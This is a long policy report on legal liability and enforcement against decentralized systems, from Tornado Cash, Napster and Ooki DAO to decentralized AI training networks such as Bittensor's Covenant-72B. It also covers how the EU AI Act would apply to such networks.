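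Suppose a developer had published the same contracts, destroyed the keys, taken no tokens and left. An American prosecutor would struggle to show that this person had agreed with anyone to move criminal money, or had known of thefts that had not yet happened. The outcome in the Netherlands is less certain. The East Brabant judges thought it foreseeable from the start that thieves would use Tornado Cash, and held its designers responsible for how it worked. But they relied largely on Pertsev's later conduct to infer that he had accepted the risk, and said he could have distanced himself by ceasing to promote the service and warning people about the abuse. A developer with no further involvement would have had a much better case than Pertsev.

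The prosecutors' position, that the founders kept running the service and profiting from it, also has a weakness, because almost every online business learns at some point that it has a criminal among its customers. *Expert opinion to the Court of Appeal in the Netherlands*, which Coin Center wrote with the DeFi Education Fund for Pertsev's defense, gives the example of a game developer who keeps paying for web hosting after learning that a player has used stolen money. Few people would think this developer should go to prison.

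Tornado Cash differs from the game in scale and purpose. Almost 30% of its ether came from crime, and it existed to hide where money came from, as launderers need to do. But no court has said what share of criminal use turns an ordinary business into a criminal one. A test based only on knowledge and continued operation would give developers little idea of whether they are criminally liable.

The effect of the founders' continued work is also uncertain. If they had quit, the pools would have kept accepting stolen ether, though they would have been less convenient for thieves. The Dutch court found that the Axie Infinity thieves had used relayers to withdraw, and the ether they stole made up about a third of the total in the indictment. The founders' later work therefore probably helped the thieves in the largest case, but the evidence is much weaker for many of the others.

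### The Justice Department's 2025 policies

In April 2025 Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, wrote in a memo titled *Ending Regulation by Prosecution* that the Justice Department "is not a digital assets regulator". He told prosecutors to stop charging regulatory violations in cryptocurrency cases, including unlicensed money transmitting, unless the defendant knew of the requirement and willfully violated it. Prosecutors dropped the registration branch against Storm because of this policy, but it did not rule out the third branch, under which the jury later convicted him.

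Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the department's Criminal Division, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He also said the department would not approve new charges under the third branch if the software was truly decentralized, did nothing except automate transactions between users, and gave nobody else custody or control of users' assets. This is close to the test Storm had asked Failla to adopt.

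The change has brought developers limited relief. Galeotti's promise covered new charges, and the government is still defending Storm's conviction and preparing to retry him. The two founders of Samourai Wallet, another mixing service, received prison sentences of five and four years after pleading guilty. Samourai never had custody of users' bitcoin either, though its founders ran a server that coordinated the mixing. The policies are instructions to prosecutors that a later administration can withdraw, and section 1960 has not changed.

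### Bills that would protect developers

Several members of Congress want to put a control test into law. The best-known proposal, the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, would exempt developers and service providers from money transmitter rules if they can't move users' assets on their own. A narrower bill, the Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act, would limit section 1960 to businesses that control their customers' money.

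The House of Representatives included a version of the first proposal in the Clarity Act, a broad bill on cryptocurrency markets that it passed in July 2025. The Senate has moved more slowly, partly because two committees share responsibility for the bill. One approved its part in January 2026 on a party-line vote, and both still had issues to settle that spring, according to Akin Gump (2026). The leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee objected that the exemption would make unlicensed money transmitting harder to prosecute. On July 22, Senator Cynthia Lummis released a text merging the committees' work, according to Gibson Dunn's *Digital Assets Recent Updates* (2026).

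Neither bill seems to have become law by early December 2026. Either will lapse if it is not law when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A control test would probably have protected Storm from the charge the jury convicted him of, since he could not move anyone's deposit. It would not have protected him from the money laundering and sanctions charges, because neither requires the defendant to be a money transmitter.

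The test would also affect how developers design their software, because the surest way to qualify for the exemption would be to give up every power over users' money. The Dutch court held that choice against Pertsev. A developer who kept a way to freeze stolen funds would be better able to help victims, but might lose the exemption.

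## Did enforcement stop the activity?

Enforcement usually reduced use of the targeted service, in one case by about 90%, but many users moved to something similar. Napster was the only one of the four main cases in which the system was shut down, because its users' searches ran through servers the company controlled.

An enforcement action can aim to punish a person or company, to reduce use of a system, or to make the system unable to run. The table uses these aims to assess the cases already described, a later case against the file-sharing company LimeWire, and the record industry's suits against individual users.

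| Action | Punished someone? | Reduced use? | Ended the system? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Napster injunction, 2001 | Yes, the company went bankrupt | Yes, but users moved to other networks | Yes |
| Grokster and StreamCast, 2005–2007 | Yes, including a $50 million judgment | No good measurement | No |
| Suits against users, 2003–2008 | Yes, about 35,000 defendants | Partly, and perhaps briefly | No |
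| LimeWire injunction, 2010 | Yes, a $105 million settlement | Yes | Only for newer versions |
| Ooki DAO judgment, 2023 | Yes, the founders had already paid $250,000 | Unknown | No evidence that it did |
| Tornado Cash sanctions, 2022–2025 | TORN holders lost money | Yes, while they lasted | No |
| Tornado Cash prosecutions | Yes, two convictions, neither final | No visible effect | No |

### Napster's users went elsewhere

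Napster switched off file transfers in July 2001. The research firm Webnoize estimated that people had copied about 2.8 billion files through Napster in February, its busiest month, and about 3 billion in August through four rival networks, including FastTrack, which Grokster used. The comparison overstates the growth, since some people were already using the rivals in February, but file sharing clearly survived Napster's shutdown and moved to networks that were harder to close.

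The record industry's trade association, the RIAA, then went after users, suing 261 people in September 2003 and about 35,000 in total by the end of 2008, when it gave up suing on this scale. Most defendants settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, one of the few who went to trial, ended up owing $222,000 for sharing 24 songs.

Surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project suggest that the suits had a large immediate effect. In spring 2003, 29% of American internet users said they downloaded music, and by the end of the year only 14% did. The share rose to 18% by February 2004. But people may have become less willing to admit to something that could get them sued, and Pew's question also covered paid downloads, which Apple had begun selling in April 2003.

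Researchers who measured the networks directly found less change. Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity*, followed about 2,000 users and found that the heaviest sharers cut back sharply, but plenty of music remained available. The RIAA was suing people for offering files, so a user could stop offering them and keep downloading. Karagiannis, Broido and colleagues (2004), in *Is P2P Dying or Just Hiding?*, measured traffic on a major internet link and found no decline in file sharing. Newer programs disguised their traffic, so older counting methods had missed much of it.

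### LimeWire and the piracy websites

On October 26, 2010, Judge Kimba Wood ordered the company behind LimeWire, then the most popular file-sharing program in the United States, to disable it. She had already found the company liable for inducing copyright infringement, the theory the Supreme Court adopted in Grokster. The company could disable recent versions remotely, but older ones kept working because they connected to Gnutella, a network the company did not control.

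The market research firm NPD surveyed Americans who got music from file-sharing networks. The share using LimeWire fell from 56% in the third quarter of 2010 to 32% in the fourth. The order against LimeWire came almost four weeks into the fourth quarter. The share using FrostWire, a program based on LimeWire's published code, rose from 10% to 21% over the same period, so many people had switched to a close copy.

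NPD also found that 9% of American internet users were getting music from file-sharing networks at the end of 2010, down from 16% three years earlier. The injunction can explain only part of this decline, because legal ways to hear music online were growing throughout those years. Later declines are even harder to attribute to the injunction, because Spotify opened in the United States in July 2011.

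Studies of piracy websites separate the effect of enforcement from other trends more convincingly. In January 2012, US authorities closed Megaupload, which stored users' files on its own servers. *Gone in 60s* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) compared 12 countries and found that digital film sales rose more where the site had been more popular. It estimated that the closure raised two studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5% over the next 18 weeks. *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) found some evidence that the closure raised cinema revenue for blockbusters but none that it did so for smaller films, which may have lost the publicity that piracy gave them.

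Closing a single site may not reduce piracy for long. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) studied the 2011 closure of Kino.to, a popular German streaming site. Illegal viewing fell only briefly because new sites quickly appeared. Viewers also spread across more sites, which would make closing any one of them less effective.

British courts instead ordered internet providers to block access to piracy sites. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2015), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, found that blocking The Pirate Bay alone in 2012 did not increase the use of legal services. Users went to other piracy sites or got around the block. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 raised affected users' visits to paid streaming services by about 12%. The same economists found that blocking another 53 sites in 2014 cut total piracy among affected users by 22%. The film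 industry's trade association has helped fund their research group, but the Pirate Bay result was not one the industry would have wanted. Enforcement against interchangeable services seems to work much better when it covers many of them at once.

### Ooki after the judgment

Nobody seems to have published a study of trading on the Ooki protocol before and after the June 2023 judgment, and it is unclear whether the DAO ever paid its penalty. The order to take down the website could make the protocol harder to reach, but the smart contracts stayed on the blockchains. Token holders could have used their keys to shut the contracts down, but none of them were before the court, so it could not order them to.

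Even a measured fall in trading would be hard to attribute to enforcement. Hackers had taken about $55 million from the project in November 2021, almost a year before the CFTC sued, so many customers would have had reason to leave anyway.

### Who cut off Tornado Cash

A Tornado Cash deposit depends on several intermediaries. A website prepares it, and a node provider, which connects apps to Ethereum, passes it on. A builder then gathers transactions into a block, and a proposer chooses which block to add to the ledger. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) found that cooperation with the sanctions was strongest near the user and weakened closer to the ledger.

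The website, its page on the code-hosting site GitHub and the founders' email accounts were offline within hours of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash’s Accounts Are Disabled After US Sanctions* (2022). GitHub said that trade laws required it to restrict sanctioned customers. By the next day the two big node providers, Infura and Alchemy, had stopped serving the website, according to The Block's *Infura and Alchemy are now blocking access to Tornado Cash* (2022). A lawyer for Infura's owner said the company had to end the relationship because it was based in the US. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, froze the USDC held at the sanctioned addresses, about $75,000 according to the cryptocurrency critic David Gerard.

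Users could still reach the pools by typing commands instead of using the website, and supporters posted copies of the site and the code. Forkast's *What is the future for cryptocurrency mixers after U.S. sanctions* reported that the code returned to GitHub later that year.

Relayers, who submit withdrawals for a fee, also had reason to fear prosecution. Three of the largest made their last transaction within days of the announcement, and seven of the ten largest never returned, according to Bitquery's *Tornado Cash is coming back?*. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, analyzed every deposit into the Ethereum pools from 2019 to August 12, 2026.

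Compliance was patchy among the operators who help add transactions to the ledger. Ethermine, the miner that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped processing them as soon as the sanctions began, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). (Miners did the work of builders and proposers until September 2022.) Some relays, which pass blocks from builders to proposers, promised to filter out sanctioned transactions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) found that these relays filtered out most of them, but that every one let some through. When the Treasury sanctioned more addresses on November 8, 2022, the relay run by Flashbots took two days to update its list.

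Because other builders and relays kept accepting the transactions, the main effect was a delay of about six seconds, which would deter few people laundering stolen money. In 2022 the median sanctioned transaction waited 14.93 seconds to enter the ledger, compared with 8.87 seconds for an ordinary one, according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on how Ethereum blocks are built.

The biggest change among builders came a year after the sanctions, when Judge Pitman upheld them in August 2023. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues take this as evidence that builders had been unsure whether the sanctions applied to them until a clear ruling settled it. From then until the data end in December, one company, Titan Builder, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that went through the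 large builders.

Titan built only about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks, but a new block appears every 12 seconds, so it still produced one about every two minutes. One willing builder was enough to keep the pools usable. Brownworth and colleagues call this fragile, since the service would have become much slower if Titan had also stopped including the pools' transactions.

Proposers did not change their behavior after the sanctions. The two largest, which together added about 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions, while others never accepted them. Proposers cannot see a block's contents before choosing it, but they could easily have avoided these transactions because they know who built each block, according to *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions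 also paid 15% to 23% less in fees, and Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the people who accepted them acted on principle. Their data are stronger evidence against a financial motive than for a principled one, because some proposers may have been foreign or may have believed that the sanctions did not cover them.

Ethereum's developers are trying to stop builders from excluding transactions. Under a change scheduled for late 2026, a committee will list transactions that builders must include. In *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists*, Spiesberger (2026) calculates that bribing the whole committee to leave out a transaction would cost less than €2 a block, and proposes a version with stronger penalties. If either version works, governments will have fewer intermediaries through which to enforce future sanctions.

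### How far use of Tornado Cash fell

Brownworth and colleagues report that weekly deposits on Ethereum fell by 74%, from an average of 1,184 between January 2020 and the sanctions to 307 between the sanctions and December 2023, and that withdrawals fell by 69%. TORN, the project's token, lost about 60% of its value within days, which hurt the founders and investors as well as ordinary holders.

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports a larger drop over a shorter period, with transactions falling by more than 90% within a month on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon blockchains. The two estimates are compatible because use was unusually high just before the sanctions and recovered slightly afterward. Bitquery's counts show both effects, with 22,498 deposits in the second quarter of 2022, 3,004 in the fourth, and roughly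 4,000 to 5,000 a quarter through most of 2023 and 2024.

The studies disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because each user's deposit is hidden among the others. Cristodaro and colleagues say that the Ethereum pools lost more than two-thirds of their ether within 18 months and kept shrinking after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Their own deposit and withdrawal totals contradict this, leaving about 148,000 ether in the pools in June 2025, compared with a little over 200,000 before the sanctions. Bitquery gives a similar figure, 153,816, for the end of that month, and shows the balance falling to about 88,000 in September 2022 and then mostly rising. Brownworth and colleagues also found that all but the largest pool came to hold more than before. The sanctions therefore greatly reduced the use of Tornado Cash without destroying the privacy it offered.

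Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, since cryptocurrency prices had collapsed in the months before. But prices alone can't easily explain a sudden drop on three blockchains in the week of the announcement. Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had no similar mixer unaffected by the sanctions to compare with.

They also could not see where the missing users went. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, found that daily transactions fell by 97% on Tornado Cash's main service but by only 48% across all privacy services on Ethereum. The overall fall was probably smaller, because by 2025 nearly half of mixing happened on cheaper secondary networks that the 48% figure does not count. Railgun, a rival service, grew from 13% of Ethereum mixer transactions in 2022 to 71% in 2025. Since 2023 it has checked deposits against lists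 of addresses linked to hacks and sanctions. The sanctions' most useful effect may have been to push lawful users toward a service that screens deposits.

The sanctions seem to have deterred lawful users more than criminals. Before them, about 14% of Tornado Cash depositors had received their money from a centralized exchange, which normally checks customers' identities. Afterward, fewer than 3% had. These figures are only a rough guide, since money from an exchange can be criminal and money from an unknown address can be lawful. Wu and Bear also cite a finding that attackers used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum security incidents through mid-2025. Large thefts did become harder to hide among other deposits, because the ether entering the pools fell by about 90% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022.

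### What returned, and who

Tornado Cash deposits began to recover almost as soon as the Treasury lifted the sanctions. In April 2025 they were 69% higher than in March, and the number of wallets making them more than doubled, according to Bitquery. Cristodaro and colleagues found little recovery, but their data ended in June 2025. July 2026 was the busiest month in Tornado Cash's history, with 11,419 deposits.

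That record overstates the recovery. About 65% of the July deposits went into the smallest pool, which takes 0.1 ether per deposit, and they accounted for 0.6% of the money. Measured by annual value, use had reached only about 62% of its earlier peak. The number of wallets was about a third lower, but the number of people is unknown because one person can open many wallets.

The 100 biggest wallets supplied 42% of the ether deposited after the sanctions ended, up from 24% before they began. On November 5, 2025, sixteen new wallets, all funded in the same way, made deposits within about three hours of one another. The pools took in 106,940 ether that day, more than on any other. Bitquery did not try to identify the wallets' owners. On July 23, 2026, the thief who had hacked Drift, a trading protocol, put $44 million through the mixer in under two hours, according to The Defiant's *Tornado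 Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026).

The prosecutions had no visible effect on use. Police arrested Pertsev two days after the sanctions began, so nobody can separate the effect of his arrest from that of the sanctions. But deposits barely changed after his conviction in May 2024, and they were higher in each of the two quarters after Storm's conviction than in the quarter of the verdict. This is unsurprising, since neither verdict made it illegal to use the pools. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) notes that the protocol kept running after a court sent its founder to prison.

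A flaw in Tornado Cash's cryptography may now do it more damage than the sanctions or prosecutions did. On December 6, 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, urged users to withdraw their money from Tornado Cash (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). It said a cryptographic system used by such privacy apps was vulnerable to attacks by today's computers. Nobody can repair the existing pools because their code is permanent.

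## Who controls decentralized AI networks today?

For every large model that independent contributors have trained together over the internet, an identifiable organization wrote the software, chose the training text and published the finished model. The contributors mostly supplied computing power. Control is more spread out in markets for computing power and in networks that run models, but someone still maintains their software. Two of three keys are enough to change Bittensor, the blockchain underlying the largest joint training run, and one foundation appoints the keyholders.

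The earlier cases depended on similar facts, such as who held the keys to Ooki DAO's contracts and whether anyone could still change Tornado Cash's pools.

### How Covenant AI ran Covenant-72B

Bittensor pays people in newly created tokens for AI-related work. It is divided into subnets, each with its own task and rules. Miners do the work and validators score it. Each subnet's owner also gets a share of the tokens, which was 18% in August 2026. Covenant AI, a company founded by Sam Dare, owned Subnet 3 (Templar) and trained Covenant-72B there.

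Anyone with enough hardware could join. Lidin and colleagues describe a scoring system called Gauntlet, which was used to determine whose work counted. In each round, contributors trained for 20 minutes on text assigned to them, then compressed and uploaded their model updates. A validator tested a sample of these updates by measuring the model's error on a small batch of text before and after applying them. If a contributor's update reduced error more on random text than on the assigned text, the contributor got a negative score, because this suggested copying. The validator also scaled the updates so that no single contributor could dominate the average.

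Each round counted work from at most 20 contributors. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted work per round and 16.9 had it accepted, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. "Permissionless" meant that anyone could submit work, but the validator could still reject it. Lidin and colleagues do not say who ran the validator, which a court would want to know first.

Covenant's team made the other decisions. It chose a public collection of web text for most of the training and a richer mix, including code and mathematics, for the end. It also prepared the text in advance and stored it online for contributors to download.

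The team also changed the plan during the run. It extended the training schedule when too few contributors joined, and it made the updates to the shared model after each round smaller when progress stalled late in the run. It did the final stage, which turned the model into a chatbot, without the network, and then released the weights under an open license.

The run also depended on Cloudflare, an American company. Contributors uploaded their changes to Cloudflare's storage service, and everyone else downloaded them from there. Cloudflare had no say in the training, but it could have closed the accounts. Covenant could presumably have moved to another provider with some delay.

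If Covenant had quit halfway, the run would probably have stopped, since nobody else was choosing the training text or setting the schedule. But Covenant published intermediate versions of the model as well as the final one, so someone with enough machines could now continue training from any of them without asking Covenant.

### The other training runs

Prime Intellect approved every contributor to its first run, INTELLECT-1, which was small enough for the company to know them all. At its peak, the run had about 14 groups of machines with 112 GPUs in total.

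Anyone could contribute computing power to the INTELLECT-2 training run, but contributors only generated attempts at problems for reinforcement learning. Separate training nodes used these attempts to adjust an existing model, QwQ-32B. According to Epoch AI, generating the attempts took four times as much computing power as the training nodes used. Contributors made none of the decisions, and whoever ran the training nodes could have ended the run by switching them off. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

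Hu and Rong put Prime Intellect at the "fully decentralized" end of their scale of training methods. That label fits where the machines were in the first two runs, but not who was in charge.

Nous Research, another startup, built a network called Psyche. The network's first large model, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, used Nous's own method for compressing updates and a mixture of three public datasets. Only approved contributors could join, and the weights are on Hugging Face under the Psyche Foundation's name.

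Pluralis gives each contributor only a slice of the model, which is unusable without the others. A contributor to Covenant-72B had a full copy and could have carried on alone with enough money, so a run shut down by Pluralis would leave less behind. Yet if the contributors could keep a run going without Pluralis, no single one of them could halt it either. Alexander Long, who founded the company, calls this the "No-Off Problem". It is a problem for a future network, because Pluralis itself organized the runs it has completed.

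Developers have also shown that they can stop a run, as those behind Orion-100B did.

### Markets for computing power, and Chutes

Akash and io.net match people who have spare GPUs with people who want to rent them. Hu and Rong describe both as open to any supplier or buyer, with the protocol doing the matching. The customer decides what to run. The supplier owns the machine and can unplug it, but the customer can then rent another. It is therefore easy to identify who controls a single job, but that control is of limited use.

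The two networks differ in who controls the market as a whole. Akash gave holders of its token a vote on changes to its software, while a company also called io.net built the io.net network and sells access to it. Stopping either network would require reaching the people who maintain its software and website as well as its suppliers.

Chutes, which runs open models for customers, is Subnet 64 on Bittensor. TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days* reports that it processes more than 50 billion tokens of text a day. One of its developers, Durbin, described the team as a group of independent corporations with no CEO, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*. A smart contract locks up the team's funds and pays members out of the returns, which makes it hard for one person to take the money. The arrangement doesn't hide who runs Chutes, because corporations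 have names and addresses.

| Network | Who built it | Who could take part | Who published the weights | Who could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | Contributors it approved | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | Anyone, but only to produce attempts | Prime Intellect | Whoever ran the training nodes |
| Consilience (Psyche) | Nous Research | Approved contributors | Psyche Foundation | Probably Nous or the foundation |
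| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, on Bittensor | Anyone with the hardware, subject to scoring | Covenant AI | Covenant AI, and indirectly Bittensor's key holders |
| Pluralis's runs | Pluralis | Volunteers, each with a slice of the model | No contributor had them all | Probably Pluralis |
| Akash | Its founding company | Anyone, as supplier or customer | Customers choose their own models | Each supplier, for its own machines |
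| io.net | The company io.net | Anyone, as supplier or customer | Customers choose their own models | Each supplier, and the company for its own service |
| Chutes | A group of corporations | Node operators on Bittensor | Other developers | The corporations, for their own service |

Customers pay the suppliers on Akash and io.net, while volunteers lent Pluralis their machines. Covenant's contributors earned Bittensor's tokens, so their income depended on a blockchain that Covenant did not control.

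### Three keys to Bittensor

Bittensor's software has an administrator's account, called sudo, that can change anything on the blockchain, including its payment rules. The Opentensor Foundation, which created Bittensor, appoints three developers, known as the Triumvirate, to hold the keys. Any two of them can use the account together. The mid-2026 version of Bittensor's *Governance* confirms that upgrades still go through this account and that there is no voting on the blockchain.

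Token holders had more say two years ago, at least formally. According to the December 2024 version of Bittensor's *Governance*, the Triumvirate's proposals needed approval from more than half of a "Senate" made up of the largest validators. Bittensor has since deleted the Senate from its software, and the replacement isn't running yet.

The foundation also controls who adds transactions to the ledger. According to Bittensor's description of its chain, only approved authorities can add them, and the administrator's account can change the list of authorities. The Tornado Cash sanctions failed to keep transactions off Ethereum because one willing company was enough to include them. A government that wanted to keep a subnet's transactions off Bittensor would have far fewer people to compel.

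*Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026), published by BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, claims that no central entity has had the power to override the network since co-founder Jacob Steeves gave up his formal role in February 2026. Bittensor's own documents contradict this. The article is more useful on a change that got less attention. On April 2, the foundation gave up some control by handing nine code repositories, including the main tools people use to interact with Bittensor, to a single new organization, Latent 11.

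### Covenant AI leaves

A week later, on April 9, Dare announced that Covenant was leaving Bittensor. He wrote that the network's central promise, that no single entity controls it, "is a lie". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that he called its governance "decentralization theatre" and said Steeves really controlled the Triumvirate and made changes whenever he liked. Dare said Steeves was trying to regain control of Covenant after it grew too big to manage, and had punished it in four ways.

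Steeves answered each charge the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026):

- Dare said Steeves had suspended the flow of new tokens to Covenant's three subnets. Steeves said he had no power to do that. He had sold some of the subnets' own tokens because the subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all their rewards instead of paying miners.
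- Dare said Steeves had taken away Covenant's power to moderate its own chat channels. Steeves said he had briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, and had then restored the power.
- Dare said Steeves had declared Covenant's infrastructure obsolete without consulting anyone. Steeves said he wasn't sure what this meant.
- Dare said Steeves had timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on Covenant. Steeves said the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams.

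Both men could be telling the truth about the first charge. Since December 2025, each subnet's share of new tokens had depended on the money flowing into or out of it, according to a Bittensor roadmap last edited in February 2026. Anyone who sold a subnet's tokens therefore reduced its income, and a large holder could reduce it a lot. Steeves needed no special key to reduce Covenant's income, and Dare would have seen it fall either way.

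Steeves did not respond to the more important accusation, that he controlled the Triumvirate. On the day Dare left, a new website called Tao Papers published what it said were internal documents from whistleblowers. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, the site claimed that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 had come from infrastructure Steeves controlled, and that the other two key holders had signed within minutes. The whistleblowers are unnamed, and nobody seems to have confirmed the figures. The quick signatures may also be innocent, since the three could have agreed on upgrades privately beforehand.

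Dare gave people reason to doubt him when, within hours of the announcement, he sold his subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, Bittensor's main token, worth roughly $10 million. TAO fell from $338 to about $262, and subnet tokens lost an estimated $300 million in value, according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*. Much of the Bittensor community called the sale a "rug pull", in which a founder sells out and leaves the other investors with the losses.

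The owner of another subnet, who goes by Fish, defended Steeves, saying he had built the first versions of two of Covenant's subnets, including Templar. Fish said Steeves had also found Dare developers, given him startup money and handed him Templar's owner key for free. According to Fish, the sales came to about 5% of Steeves's tokens. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Steeves's figure, which was a share of everything he had invested.

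Astrid Intelligence, a company invested in Bittensor, took the opposite view from Dare. It noted that the network had kept running and concluded that no single participant could disrupt it, according to Morningstar's *IN BRIEF*. Covenant's departure does show that Bittensor can survive the loss of a major project, but Covenant never had the keys, so the episode isn't evidence of what the keyholders can do.

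### What a court could use

In the earlier cases, courts learned who was in charge from what people had written or said before the cases began. Kistner explained on a public call why he was giving bZx to a DAO, and Pertsev's chats showed what he knew. Insiders in a working network rarely have a reason to talk about who really controls it unless they fall out. A plaintiff can then learn from their dispute whom to question and which messages to request.

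Dare's announcement would not prove much by itself. If a plaintiff offered it in an American court to prove what it alleges, it would generally be hearsay, because Dare made the statement outside court. He would have to testify, and Steeves's lawyers would ask him about the $10 million. His accusation that Steeves used the other key holders as legal insulation would be very damaging if messages between the three backed it up, but otherwise close to worthless.

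If Steeves were the defendant, a plaintiff could use his own posts against him. He has admitted overruling Dare in a chat channel, but control of a chat server is weak evidence of control over a blockchain. He also wrote, "I don't have any privilege beyond what normal TAO holders have." A plaintiff could test that claim against the signatures on past upgrades. These are public but identify keys, not people, so a court would need testimony or company records to learn who signed.

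Fish's defense of Steeves might be the statement most useful to a plaintiff. Fish wanted to show that Steeves had been generous, but someone who designs a subnet, funds it and picks its owner looks a lot like one of its founders. Steeves is also listed as a co-author, with Dare, of the 2025 paper that introduced Gauntlet. A plaintiff harmed by a model like Covenant-72B could argue that Steeves had helped build the system that produced it.

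Bittensor's own documents are better evidence than any of this. The February roadmap calls Bittensor "an operationally centralized project" on its way to full decentralization, and explains that the foundation has kept control from the beginning to protect the project. If the foundation were sued, its lawyers would find it very hard to argue that nobody was in charge.

### Plans to give up the keys

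Bittensor has gone furthest in planning to remove its remaining points of control. Steeves responded to Covenant's exit by promising that ownership of a subnet would depend on commitment. Since July 2026, people have been able to lock up a subnet's tokens for long periods, and anyone who locks up enough can take over from the owner. In August the threshold for a single account became 18%, according to Bittensor's *Releases*. But in May, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that takeovers could begin only after a transaction from the administrator's account.

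The same article described a plan to dissolve the Opentensor Foundation. Steeves presented the plan, although he had supposedly become an ordinary participant three months earlier.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, explains what would replace the administrator's account:

1. One of at most 20 approved people proposes a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote, and two of its three members must agree.
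3. Up to 32 reviewers, drawn from the largest validators and the owners of the most valuable subnets, have one to two days to object.
4. The change takes effect unless at least 51% of the reviewers vote against it. If 75% vote in favor, it takes effect at once.

This would be a weak check on the Triumvirate, because reviewers who don't vote are in effect voting yes. The Triumvirate would also have to agree before anything could pass. The February roadmap would have let the reviewers replace the Triumvirate's members over time, but under the August plan appointments would go through the same process, which the Triumvirate can block.

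The system is also late. In May Steeves said it would arrive that summer, but according to the August plan it was not yet running. Bittensor's list of upgrades through October does not include it, and it seems not to have started by early December. Opening up the right to add transactions to the ledger has also stalled, partly because the feature that hides pending transactions from traders relies on a single key.

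The training companies have shown less urgency. Covenant says it will continue its work outside Bittensor. Prime Intellect moved from approved contributors to open ones, then returned to a centralized setting, probably because it is easier to train a good model that way. If that remains true, the developers with the most capable networks will have a practical reason to keep control, whatever the law encourages.

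## Which theories would reach a decentralized training run?

In every case so far, somebody had broken a law before a court had to decide who was responsible. Napster's users had copied music illegally, hackers had sent stolen ether through Tornado Cash, and Ooki DAO had run a futures business without registering. Training an AI model is usually lawful, so a theory that holds one person liable for another's violation often wouldn't apply. Legislatures can fill that gap by putting duties on the people who train or release large models, as the EU, California and New York have done. Only the EU's law covers runs as small as today's decentralized ones, and it would usually hold the coordinator responsible.

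### When training itself breaks the law

Copyright is the most likely exception. Covenant AI and its contributors each copied some or all of the training text for Covenant-72B. In 2025, two federal judges in California found that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use on the facts before them, but one refused to excuse a company for building a library of pirated books. Other judges don't have to follow these trial court rulings.

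If the copying in a run were unlawful, the file-sharing cases would apply with little change. The coordinator would have infringed directly by copying the text and distributing it. Each contributor would also have infringed directly, because copyright infringement doesn't require knowledge. Someone who lends one machine to a training run therefore faces more legal risk under copyright law than under any of the AI statutes.

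People may also use the finished model to commit crimes. Those crimes would happen after training ends, so they matter more to whoever runs or hosts the model.

### Whom the EU's AI Act binds

The AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a provider is a person, public authority, agency "or other body" that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Uploading the weights to a public site counts as placing the model on the market, even if the download is free and the provider is outside Europe. Most of the duties therefore depend on releasing a model rather than training it.

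The guidelines also cover models that different people or organizations develop for a collaborative, which then releases them. The provider is usually the coordinator, but it might be the collaborative itself, depending on the facts. Judge Orrick had to work out from state and federal law whether Ooki DAO could be sued, whereas the Commission has answered much of the equivalent question for AI models in advance. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

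The act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", so a group of unpaid hobbyists might argue that it doesn't apply to them. That argument would be much weaker for a startup whose contributors earn tradable tokens.

A provider's duties depend largely on how much computation went into the model. The Commission normally treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if more than 10²³ operations went into it. Its provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

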